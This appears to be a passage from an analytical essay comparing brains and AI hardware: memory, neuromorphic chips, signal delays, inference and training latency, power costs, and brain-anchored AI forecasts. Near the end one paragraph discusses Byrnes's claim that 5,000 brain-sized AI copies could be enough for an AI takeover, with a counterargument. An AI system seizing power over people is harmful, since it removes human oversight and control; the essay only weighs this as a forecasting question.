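| Mouse cortex, 4.7 bits per synapse | 330 | – |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | up to 4.4 | a few microseconds |
| Memory stacks beside the processor (HBM) | about 360 | 15 milliseconds |
| microSD card | about 6,000 | nearly two hours |

The memory stacks beside the processor are about four times as dense as human cortex and deliver their contents far faster than a brain uses its synapses. But they only store weights, so the processor still has to fetch them and relies on batching. A synapse takes up more space than a memory cell of similar capacity, but it also contains the machinery that applies the weight and changes it during learning.

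Engineers can keep weights beside the arithmetic units by storing them in SRAM. In a systolic array, for example, the weights stay in the memories of many small cores, and only inputs and intermediate results move between cores. However, SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its cells have barely shrunk in recent manufacturing generations. Even Cerebras's processor, which is made from an entire silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, may need external memory for a large model.

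A chip designer can have dense memory or memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, but having both is hard. The brain combines the two partly because it is slow. A synapse that acts about once a second doesn't need fast circuits, and it produces so little heat that billions of synapses can sit in a solid block.

### What neuromorphic machines have achieved

Neuromorphic engineers try to build that combination in silicon, and their largest machines now have billions of artificial neurons. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, released in 2021, supports up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, with memory spread among its cores. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a system about the size of a microwave oven, for Sandia National Laboratories. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which uses 960 of its Darwin 3 chips.

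| | Human brain | Hala Point | Darwin Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 1.15 billion | over 2 billion |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 128 billion | over 100 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,200 to 12,000 | 111 | about 50 |
| Power | 20 W | up to 2,600 W | about 2,000 W |
| Power per synapse | 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-13 W | 2 × 10^-8 W | 2 × 10^-8 W |

Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey's neuron count with a macaque's, which is about six billion. Darwin Monkey has only about 50 synapses per neuron, so it compares much less favorably by synapse count. Both machines use 100,000 to a million times as much power per synapse as a brain.

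The gap is smaller per operation, because the machines run faster. Intel says Hala Point can run its full set of neurons 20 times faster than a brain and process 380 trillion synaptic operations a second. At 2,600 watts, that comes to about 7 picojoules per operation, or 24 to 240 times what the brain uses per synaptic event. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) also say, in *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks*, that spiking networks on neuromorphic chips are much less energy-efficient than the brain. Hala Point also uses about 20 times as much energy per operation as a Rubin GPU at peak 8-bit speed, though the GPU needs batching to reach that speed.

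SpiNNaker2, developed at Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processor cores that simulate neurons in software and exchange spikes as short messages. The machine planned for Dresden has about five million cores and could simulate at least five billion simple neurons. The drawback of this flexibility is that the chips keep most of their data in separate memory and have to fetch it.

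The original SpiNNaker simulated a standard model of a small patch of cortex at the speed of real brain tissue. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, with realistic numbers of connections. Conventional processors and GPUs have since run the same model faster than real time, so the task doesn't require neuromorphic hardware.

IBM's NorthPole chip has given some of the best results on practical tasks. It performs ordinary neural-network arithmetic, without spikes, and keeps all its weights in 224 megabytes of memory distributed across the chip. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it used 25 times less energy to classify an image than a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process.

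The limited memory becomes a problem with language models. In 2024 IBM spread a model with three billion 4-bit weights across 16 NorthPole cards. They produced about 28,000 tokens a second on 672 watts, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. These figures imply about 28 users at once and 0.024 joules per token. Per parameter, this is about the same energy as calculated earlier for a Rubin GPU serving 28 users with 8-bit weights. NorthPole is made with a much older manufacturing process, but the GPU figure includes the rest of the server and IBM's covers only the cards.

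Results for spiking chips depend heavily on the task. In a 2021 survey of work on the first Loihi chip, Intel's Mike Davies and colleagues found little or no benefit for conventional networks that pass signals straight from input to output. Networks with feedback, precisely timed spikes and sparse activity did much better, sometimes using orders of magnitude less time and energy than conventional methods. More recently, researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small GPU and used about half the energy.

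According to Zhejiang University, Darwin Monkey has also run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and simulated the brains of several animals. This shows that the machine is versatile, but not that it is more efficient than GPUs, which can also run DeepSeek's models.

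## Transmission delay and the size of a system that works as one

Wires take up space, and signals take time to travel along them. In a brain, a signal can take many times longer to arrive than a spike lasts, which limits how closely distant regions can work together. Electronic signals travel far faster, but a chip also performs far more operations while a signal is in transit.

### What speed costs an axon

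A spike moves along an axon because current entering at one point raises the voltage of the membrane just ahead, which then fires. A bare axon repeats this along its whole length, but an axon wrapped in myelin does so only at gaps in the wrapping. Lecture notes from Millersville University give speeds of up to 120 metres per second for large axons with myelin and 0.5 metres per second for small ones without it. A signal from head to toe would take 0.02 seconds at the faster speed and 4 seconds at the slower one.

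Thicker axons also carry signals faster. Speed grows roughly as the square root of the diameter in axons without myelin, and in direct proportion to the diameter in axons with it. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) puts the increase for myelinated axons at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the cross-sectional area with myelin and sixteen times without it. Some animals have giant unmyelinated axons that reach 35 metres per second, but these are almost a millimetre thick. A myelinated axon should reach the same speed at 7 micrometres, and about 20,000 of those would fit in the cross-section of one giant axon.

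Fast axons are bulky. In monkeys, according to BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity*, the fastest axons are about 20 micrometres thick and carry spikes at 120 metres per second, while the slowest are 0.1 micrometres thick and carry them at 0.3 metres per second. The fastest are 400 times as fast but take up 40,000 times as much volume for the same length. A human brain couldn't use them throughout, because ten billion axons, each 10 centimetres long, would fill about 0.8 litres at a thickness of 1 micrometre and more than 300 litres at 20 micrometres.

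The last column below compares each delay with the duration of a spike (1 millisecond) or one cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip (0.5 nanoseconds).

| Path | Speed | Delay | Delay in spikes or clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm of thin axon | 1 m/s | 100 ms | 100 spikes |
| 10 cm of thick myelinated axon | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 spike |
| 3 cm of wire across a chip | at best half the speed of light | 0.2 ns | 0.4 cycles |
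| 100 m of fibre across a data hall | two-thirds of the speed of light | 500 ns | 1,000 cycles |

Long wires on a chip are slower than this in practice because of their resistance. A signal in the fibre travels 1,000 times as far as one in the fast axon, in 1/2,000 of the time. But relative to how fast the components work, a signal takes much longer to cross a data hall than to cross a brain.

### How delay may have shaped the brain

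Wen and Chklovskii looked for the brain layout that would give neurons many connections while keeping delays short. They began with a network in which every neuron's branches come within reach of every other's. A network of n neurons has about n² possible synapses, so its volume grows as n² and its width as n^(2/3). At the wire thickness that best balances speed against crowding, about a micrometre, signals travel at roughly 1 metre per second. If delays are limited to a millisecond, the network can have about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of densely interconnected cortex.

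The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons. If it kept this all-to-all layout, it would be several metres wide and signals would take seconds to cross it. Suppose instead that each neuron keeps its local connections and sends just one long axon elsewhere. If N long axons of diameter D fill most of the brain, the brain's width is about √N × D. With D in micrometres, the delay is

(√N × D) / (5 × D) = √N / 5 microseconds

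or about 20 milliseconds for N = 10^10. The diameter cancels out, because thicker axons carry signals faster but make the brain wider in the same proportion. For a mouse cortex, with 10^7 neurons, the delay is about 0.6 milliseconds. These estimates are good only to within a factor of ten or so.

The same reasoning could explain why brains have separate grey and white matter. Long axons that run through a local circuit push its neurons apart and slow it down. Thickening the local wires can't make up for this, since signal speed grows only as the square root of their diameter. Bundling the long axons into separate tracts works better, even if some have to take a detour. Wen and Chklovskii predict a layer of grey matter about a millimetre thick, which is the right order of magnitude for the cortex. This supports the theory reasonably well, but the theory assumes that evolution minimised the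 average delay, and earlier researchers had tried to explain the separation by wiring volume alone.

In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) use transmission delay to explain why the two halves of the brain specialise in different tasks. Most fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres, are less than a micrometre thick. In humans, a signal in an average myelinated fibre between the temporal lobes takes over 25 milliseconds each way. One crossing might be tolerable, but a task that needed several would be very slow. They therefore suggest that the circuits for each detailed, time-critical task gather in one hemisphere. They also predict strong specialisation in elephants and whales.

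They backed this up with a simulation. Two small networks, one for each hemisphere, learned to match patterns while exchanging signals over links with a delay of either one time step or ten. The researchers then cut the links. When the networks had little time to answer, the cut did less damage to the pair with the longer delay, which suggested that its two halves had learned to work more independently.

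Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric collaboration*, shifted the short-delay results by nine time steps, the difference between the two delays, and the curves matched. The simulation therefore shows only that messages arrive later when the delay is longer. They also point out that animals with small brains have specialised hemispheres, and that people with a larger corpus callosum tend to have less specialised hemispheres, although the extra size comes mostly from thin, slow fibres. They suspect that unreliable timing, rather than long delays, leads to specialisation. While a child's brain is growing quickly, many of the crossing fibres are too thin to deliver signals at consistent times, so the hemispheres may develop separately at first and cooperate later.

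The objections leave the 25-millisecond delay standing, but they make it a weak explanation for specialisation.

### The hundred-step argument

The 100-step limit that Yudkowsky uses goes back to a 1982 argument by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. People can recognise a picture or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, so there is time for only about 100 steps in a row. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this the "hundred-step-rule" and points out that the best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were less general.

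The timing also limits how much information one neuron can send another. In a few milliseconds it can send at most a few bits, so it can't pass on a complex structure such as a sentence. The important information must be in the pattern of connections, which is how "connectionist" models got their name.

The rule limits only how many steps can happen in sequence. Synapses work in parallel, so a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second handles at least 5 × 10^13 in half a second. The rule also does little to limit slow, deliberate thought, because an hour has room for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Fewer steps fit when signals must travel long distances, and only about 20 crossings between the temporal lobes would fit into half a second.

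A large language model has roughly 100 layers, and each token passes through them in order. Producing one token therefore takes about as many serial steps as a quick human response, while a model that writes out its reasoning makes thousands of these passes. This comparison is rough because artificial networks needed five to eight layers to imitate a single simulated neuron, so 100 neural steps could correspond to several hundred layers.

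### How large a system can act as a unit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. A one-way trip can take up to 5 milliseconds, so for the fastest axons the greatest distance is

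120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, almost 90 times that of a human brain. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, which implies that signals travel at 70% of the speed of light.

The biological figure is generous, because a brain lacks the resources to connect everything with its fastest axons. At 5 metres per second, a signal covers only 2.5 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. A round trip along the average fibre between the human brain's temporal lobes takes over 50 milliseconds, so the brain fails Bostrom's test there, yet it still works as one system.

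A time limit of 10 milliseconds is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and the appropriate limit depends largely on how often the parts need to exchange signals. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) relates a system's size to the length of its cycle. If signals have to cross the whole system in every cycle, a system with nanosecond cycles can be only centimetres across. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres needs 0.04 seconds per cycle, which limits it to 25 cycles per second.

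A signal would take about 40 milliseconds to cross a planet-sized computer, not much longer than the 25 milliseconds it takes to travel between the temporal lobes of a human brain. But a 2-gigahertz chip would go through 80 million cycles in that time. Such a machine would do well on problems that split into large, fairly independent pieces, but badly on problems that need every part to react to every other part at each step.

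Signal speed also limits how fast a component can switch, because a signal has to cross it first. A component half as large in each dimension could in principle run twice as fast, and eight times as many would fit into the same space, so together they could do 16 times as much computation.

### Is silicon a million times faster?

Bostrom puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 times a second and a microprocessor's clock at about 2 billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a more cautious version of the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Suppose a transistor switches a billion times a second, a neuron fires 100 times a second, and it takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike. The machine could still think

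10^9 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000 times

as fast as a person. The page presents this as a claim about what physics allows, and it seems reasonable as far as it goes. It assumes, however, that every neuron has its own circuitry, all running at once.

Current hardware has components millions of times faster than neurons, but it uses up most of that speed because a few million multipliers do the work of hundreds of billions of connections, each handling many connections one after another. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a network that fills that memory and uses every weight can run at most 67 times a second, which is slower than a neuron's peak firing rate.

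Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency* that clock speed and signal speed rise together. Both are about a million times higher in computers than in brains, so a fast signal travels about 10 centimetres per clock tick in either. He argues that the brain is slow to save energy, estimating that a digital computer running at the brain's very low voltages could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, but that its power use would rise in proportion to its speed.

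For a fixed energy budget, a designer has to choose between speed and memory. A machine that can move 10^17 bytes per second between its memory and its arithmetic circuits could use 10^14 bytes of weights a thousand times a second, or 10^8 bytes a billion times a second. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is the better choice, at least for a machine that learns, because such a machine has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that the sensory input of a human lifetime, after compression, contains about as many bits as the brain's synapses can hold.

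GPUs are designed differently, so they run many copies of a model at once instead of one fast copy. Cannell estimated that a single 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic to run one agent at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. His brain-sized model would therefore run as about 1,000 agents on 1,000 GPUs.

The trade-off holds for a fixed power budget, but a builder can supply more power. Cannell estimates that a brain-like computer would need 10 watts at a kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. Power rises in proportion to speed, so each thought takes the same amount of energy however fast the machine runs. A data centre can easily supply 10 megawatts. Cannell objects that a brain-sized object producing that much heat would be hotter than the surface of the sun, but a builder could spread the hardware over a larger volume. At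 the power density of a Rubin rack, 10 megawatts needs about 70 cubic metres, a cube about 4 metres wide. A signal at half the speed of light crosses that cube in about 28 nanoseconds, which allows 36 million one-way crossings a second, 36,000 times the brain's top rate of about a kilohertz.

Such a machine would have to combine memory and arithmetic as closely as a synapse does, at the brain's level of energy use, and nobody knows how to build that. The million-fold figure therefore applies to components, while a large speed-up for a whole brain-like system looks physically possible but well beyond current designs.

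### How long a token takes

The useful comparison for today's models is the time between tokens. The machine figures below are for the 70-billion-parameter model used in the energy calculations, running on one Rubin GPU at its peak speeds.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One token, one user | 3.7 ms |
| One token, 200 users at once | 16 ms |
| One-way signal between human temporal lobes | over 25 ms |
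| One spoken word, at 200 words per minute | 300 ms |
| Typical quick human response | a few hundred ms |

The model produces words about 40 times as fast as a person speaks when it serves one user, and about ten times as fast for each user when it serves 200. These leads are large but far short of a factor of a million. Hidden reasoning delays the start of the answer. The memo from the energy comparison, which requires 20,000 hidden tokens, takes about 80 seconds with one user and five and a half minutes with 200. That is about 46 and 11 times as fast, respectively, as a person who needs an hour for it.

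Reading the weights takes up nearly all of the 3.7 milliseconds. Each additional user adds about 0.06 milliseconds, so with 200 users the work for individual users takes longer than reading the weights. Olin-Ammentorp plots measurements from 12 language models on H100 and B200 GPUs, in which the time between tokens also rises with batch size. Requests arrive at random times, so some may also have to wait for a batch to form.

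Splitting the weights among more GPUs shortens the time it takes to read them. Eight GPUs could read this model's weights in less than half a millisecond, and 72 could do it in 0.05 milliseconds. But the layers still have to run in order, and each one adds delay that extra hardware doesn't remove.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate how much. On an older GPU, the A100, they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, however small. A message between machines takes about another microsecond, and combining results across eight GPUs takes about ten. They settle on 9 microseconds for each multiplication together with its communication. By a rule they fitted to earlier models, a model with 70 billion parameters has about 75 layers. With two multiplications in a row per layer, that makes

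75 × 2 × 9 microseconds ≈ 1.35 milliseconds per token

Going from one GPU to 72 reduces the estimated time per token only from 3.7 to about 1.4 milliseconds. Newer hardware and better software should lower the 9 microseconds, and a chip that keeps its weights beside its arithmetic circuits avoids much of the reading. Engineers can also have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass.

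### Delay as a limit on training

Training has a second kind of serial step, which is updating the weights after each batch of tokens before starting the next. More GPUs can share the work within a batch, but they can't start the next batch early. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how large a three-month training run can get before these serial updates and data movement become obstacles.

Data movement limits the size of a training run before latency does. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ multiply-accumulates but moves only about 3d² numbers. Dividing the work among more GPUs gives each one smaller matrices, and halving d reduces the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. An H100 can do about 299 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read or write one byte, so it needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to stay busy. The links between GPUs impose a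 similar limit. With H100s and ordinary networks, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that efficiency starts to drop at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest training run at the time. Faster links that were already on sale could raise this to about 10^30 FLOP, where latency also starts to reduce efficiency.

Latency eventually stops growth altogether. A batch has to pass forward through L layers and back again, with two multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, and each batch contains b tokens, then training takes at least

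4L × t × 20N / b

With 100 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and 4 million tokens per batch, each batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month training run can therefore process about 2.2 billion batches, which limits the model to about 4 × 10^14 parameters and the run to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. This parameter count is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain. Such a run would also need about 9 × 10^15 tokens, over 6,000 times as many as Chinchilla used, so a shortage of data could easily prevent it before transmission delay does.

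The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, because the largest possible run grows as the square of b/(L × t). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested several changes for models that use all their parameters for every token.

| Setup | Training run at which efficiency drops |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary networks | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Fast links between all GPUs, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
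| Lower latency and fast links together | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Ordinary H100s, with batch size growing faster as models grow | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The last row makes the biggest difference and is the most speculative. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens hardly improve each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows slowly, as the one-sixth power of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek reported that it grows as about the one-third power, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic to rely on that. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, though there is little research on how much performance they would lose.

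NVIDIA's racks have also changed since 2024 and now join 72 GPUs with fast links, which should raise the first threshold but have much less effect on latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years and 10^31 in about seven if they kept growing at the 2024 rate of 4.2 times a year. Funding may limit growth sooner, since they calculate that even 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

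## A brain-sized network on current hardware, and what it means for forecasts

The baseline figures are enough to work out the hardware needed for a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses.

### The machine

With 10^14 weights of one byte each, the network takes up 100 terabytes. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes

100,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 347 GPUs

which fill five racks of 72. At 3,000 watts per GPU they draw about 1.04 megawatts, or 52,000 times the brain's 20 watts. With 10^15 weights, the machine needs about 3,470 GPUs in 49 racks and draws 10.4 megawatts.

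Reading the weights takes no longer in the larger machine, because each GPU reads only its own share. All of them finish in 15 milliseconds, so the machine can use every weight at most 67 times a second.

The layers also have to run in order. Suppose the network has 100 layers with two multiplications each, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds including communication, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. That adds 1.8 milliseconds to each pass and leaves about 60 passes per second. The delay could be longer in practice, since their figure includes combining results across only eight GPUs. Signal travel time hardly matters, because light crosses 10 metres of fibre in 50 nanoseconds.

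This assumes that all 347 GPUs work on every layer together. NVIDIA's fastest links join only the 72 GPUs in a rack, so engineers would probably give each rack its own block of layers. A signal would spend 15 milliseconds in each rack, and one pass would take about 74 milliseconds. With 10^15 weights, a pass would take 0.7 seconds. While one rack processes an input, the others can process different ones, so the machine's total output stays the same.

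If the network is a mixture of experts that uses 5% of its weights per pass, about the same share as Mistral Large 4, it needs just as many GPUs because it still has to store all the weights. But it reads only 5 terabytes per pass. If the active weights are spread evenly across the machine, this takes 0.75 milliseconds, which is less than the time spent on communication.

Much of that saving disappears when the machine serves many inputs at once, because different inputs use different experts. If 60 inputs each use a random 5% of the weights, together they use about 95%. The saving in arithmetic remains, but keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 9,000 inputs instead of 450.

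| | Brain | 10^14 weights | 10^15 weights | 10^14 weights, 5% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | – | 347 | 3,470 | 347 |
| Power | 20 W | 1.04 MW | 10.4 MW | up to 1.04 MW |
| Volume of racks | 1.3 litres | 7.5 m³ | 74 m³ | 7.5 m³ |
| Time to read the weights for one pass | no separate reading | 15 ms | 15 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Communication delay | over 25 ms between temporal lobes | 1.8 ms per pass | 1.8 ms per pass | 1.8 ms per pass |
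| Passes per second, all GPUs sharing each layer | – | 60 | 60 | 390 |
| Passes per second, one block of layers per rack | – | 14 | 1.4 | 185 |
| Energy per pass for a single input, all GPUs sharing each layer | – | 18 kJ | 175 kJ | up to 2.7 kJ |

A network wired like a brain would need more storage because it has to record where each connection goes. The 560 terabytes calculated earlier for 10^14 weights and their addresses would take roughly 1,940 GPUs and 5.8 megawatts, not counting memory the program needs for other purposes. In return, the machine would fetch weights only for neurons that had just fired. If each weight is needed about once per simulated second, the memory has enough bandwidth to run the network up to 67 times faster than a brain. Real hardware would fall well short of that because each spike needs only a few weights from any one GPU, and memory chips deliver data in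 larger blocks, so most of each block would be wasted.

### Many copies at brain speed

Cannell gets his figure of 1,000 agents on 1,000 GPUs from a similar calculation in *Brain Efficiency*. The GPUs needed to hold one brain-sized network can do the arithmetic for about 1,000 brains, so they can run many minds at ordinary speed but not one very fast mind. The copies share one set of weights, but each has its own inputs and train of thought.

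Sharing also saves a great deal of energy. Cannell takes a brain-sized network to have 10^15 bits of weights and assumes that each bit travels about 3 centimetres from memory to processor. At 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, one pass uses

10^15 × 10^-19 × 3 × 10^7 = 3,000 joules

or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes a second. (Byrnes and others dispute the wire figure as a law of physics, but it is close to what ordinary chip wires use.) A brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over long distances, and Cannell estimates that this is about 10,000 times more efficient, since the weights outnumber the neurons by about that much. If 1,000 copies share each fetch, the energy falls to 3 joules per copy, or 300 watts at 100 passes a second. That is consistent with his overall estimate of a kilowatt or less per agent.

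Cannell's ratio of one copy per GPU is roughly right for a Rubin. The 347 GPUs can do the arithmetic for about 450 inputs, one per copy, in the 15 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. Each copy also needs memory for its own state. If that is one byte for each of 86 billion neurons, 450 copies need another 39 terabytes, or 134 more GPUs. The whole machine then has about 480 GPUs and uses 1.44 megawatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per copy. That is 160 times a brain's power and several times his estimate.

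The copies are especially useful for learning. A thousand agents running for a month gain 83 years of experience between them, which helps explain why Cannell thinks a month could be enough to train a brain-sized model. But they can't combine into one agent that thinks 1,000 times faster, because each step in a line of thought depends on the one before it.

Spreading the weights across more GPUs can make the network somewhat faster. With ten times as many GPUs, each holds a tenth as many weights and reads them in 1.5 milliseconds, so a 100-layer network could make about 300 passes a second on 10 megawatts. A hundred times the original number of GPUs would raise this only to about 510, because communication delay would take up most of each pass.

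How fast 60 passes a second is depends on what one pass does. Cannell assumes a network that takes brain-like steps of about 10 milliseconds and uses every weight at each step. At 60 steps a second, that network runs at a little over half the brain's speed, and his conclusion holds. But in a network with 100 layers, one pass corresponds roughly to a person's quick response, so the same hardware could respond perhaps 20 times as fast as a person. Today's language models work this way, so the argument for copies over speed is weaker for them than for a close imitation of the brain.

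### What the electricity costs

Byrnes compared the minimum wage with the electricity cost of a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour.

Given the figures above, whether each copy of a brain-sized network uses less than 20 kilowatts depends mostly on how many copies share the machine. The last column is the world's average electricity generation, about 3.5 terawatts, divided by the power each copy uses.

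| | Power per copy | Times the brain's power | Electricity per hour | Copies the world's electricity could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's assumption | 20 kW | 1,000 | $2 | 175 million |
| 10^14 weights, 450 copies | 3.2 kW | 160 | $0.32 | 1.1 billion |
| 10^15 weights, 450 copies | 24 kW | 1,200 | $2.40 | 146 million |
| 10^14 weights, one copy | 1,040 kW | 52,000 | $104 | 3.4 million |
| 10^15 weights, one copy | 10,400 kW | 520,000 | $1,040 | 340,000 |

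Byrnes's assumption is close to the result for 10^15 weights with 450 copies, and generous for 10^14. It fails badly for a machine that runs only one copy, because electricity for even the smaller network then costs more than most people earn. About 15 copies would have to share that machine to bring the cost below $7.25 an hour each. A company with enough work for 15 copies can easily arrange this, so his conclusion still holds for data centres.

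Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. Cannell's estimate of $1 million for a month on 1,000 GPUs comes to about $1.40 per GPU-hour. At a kilowatt per GPU, electricity would account for only about 10 cents of that. A chip that used half the energy but cost the same to buy would make each agent about 4% cheaper.

### Power supply, chips and robots

In a reply under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell wrote that the world produces less than 5 terawatts. All of that power would support only 250 million agents using 20 kilowatts each. The number of agents is somewhat lower using the actual electricity generation in the table.

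His earlier claims were more optimistic. At a kilowatt per agent, he thought the world could support billions of agents "without dramatically increasing total world power production". Two billion would use 2 terawatts, more than half of all electricity generated today. The claim is easier to defend if he meant all the energy people use, most of which isn't electricity. He also expected that neuromorphic hardware could eventually run up to a trillion agents at 10 watts each. That would take 10 terawatts, about three times current electricity generation.

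These limits are very far from what one company needs. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has room for 40,000 GPUs, which could run about 37,000 copies of a network with 10^14 weights, or about 5,000 copies of one with 10^15. If the data centre ran only one copy of each network, it would hold 115 different networks of the smaller size or 11 of the larger.

Chip supply is a tighter limit than electricity for now. In the same discussion in 2023, Cannell estimated that NVIDIA made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. A million Rubin GPUs could run about 930,000 copies of the smaller network using 3 gigawatts, less than a tenth of 1% of the world's electricity. Ten million would still use less than 1%. These figures support Byrnes's view that making more chips is far harder than making enough solar cells to power them.

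But power could become a constraint within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an analysis by the research group Epoch AI whose title gives a seven-month doubling time for global AI computing capacity. If growth continued at that pace and chips stopped becoming more efficient, a fleet that started with ten million Rubin GPUs would use all the world's electricity in about four years. Newer chips do more work per joule, so demand for power should grow more slowly than computing capacity. But the calculation shows why energy efficiency may matter more later than it does now.

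The number of brains that a set of chips could match depends on memory as well as computing speed. Cannell estimated that NVIDIA's GPUs from 2021 could perform 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about as much as five million brains. He compared this with the 3.6 million people born in the United States that year. Byrnes repeated the five million figure, then cut it to 5,000 because he understood Cannell to regard memory as the main constraint. Both figures can be right, because the chips could hold about 5,000 separately trained networks and run about 1,000 copies of each.

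Byrnes thinks even 5,000 would be enough for AI to take over, since Hitler and Stalin each had one brain. Those examples are better evidence of what a capable strategist can do with human followers than of how many machines a takeover would require. A commenter who works on chips for running AI models drew the opposite conclusion from the hardware shortage, arguing that a superintelligence in 2023 would have had too little suitable hardware to outthink most of humanity.

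Cannell's point about robots is stronger. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-watt brain for 100 hours, but a 3.2-kilowatt copy for less than 40 minutes. But a robot that carries its own computer can't share the weights with hundreds of other copies, so it would need all 347 GPUs, which would drain the battery in about seven seconds.

The network could instead stay in a data centre and control the robot by radio, as Byrnes imagined for brains in vats. A round trip through fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds about 10 milliseconds, which is less than the one-way delay between a person's temporal lobes. Energy efficiency therefore matters most for robots that have to work without a reliable connection.

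### Forecasts that start from the brain

Cotra's 2020 report is the most detailed attempt to turn the size of the brain into a date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, explains how it worked:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using several "biological anchors". The most plausible ones start from the computing power of a human brain. Others are much higher, including one based on all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution.
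2. Adjust the brain-based estimates for how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years, since training it on longer tasks takes more computation.
3. Combine the anchors into a weighted average.
4. Project how quickly spending on AI, computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms will grow.
5. Find the year in which a training run becomes large enough.

Cotra's median was around 2050. Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. Many forecasters now think both dates look late.

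Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch later estimated 200%, meaning that each year the same result took a third as much computation as the year before. Overall, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

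Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Even the study's unadjusted rate would have been much too low.

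The growth rate matters more than the brain estimate because the gap is so large, about twelve orders of magnitude according to the retrospective. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. An error of a factor of ten in the brain's computing power would move the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster one. Moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would shift the date by about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster. These calculations assume steady growth, unlike Cotra's, but they show why years of work on the brain estimate could matter less than the neglected growth rate.

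The choice of anchors made little difference either. Keeping only the anchor for a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. That is reassuring about the average, but it does little to justify including the extreme anchors, since an estimate dominated by the computation in nematode worms is very weak evidence about how long engineers need to build an AI.

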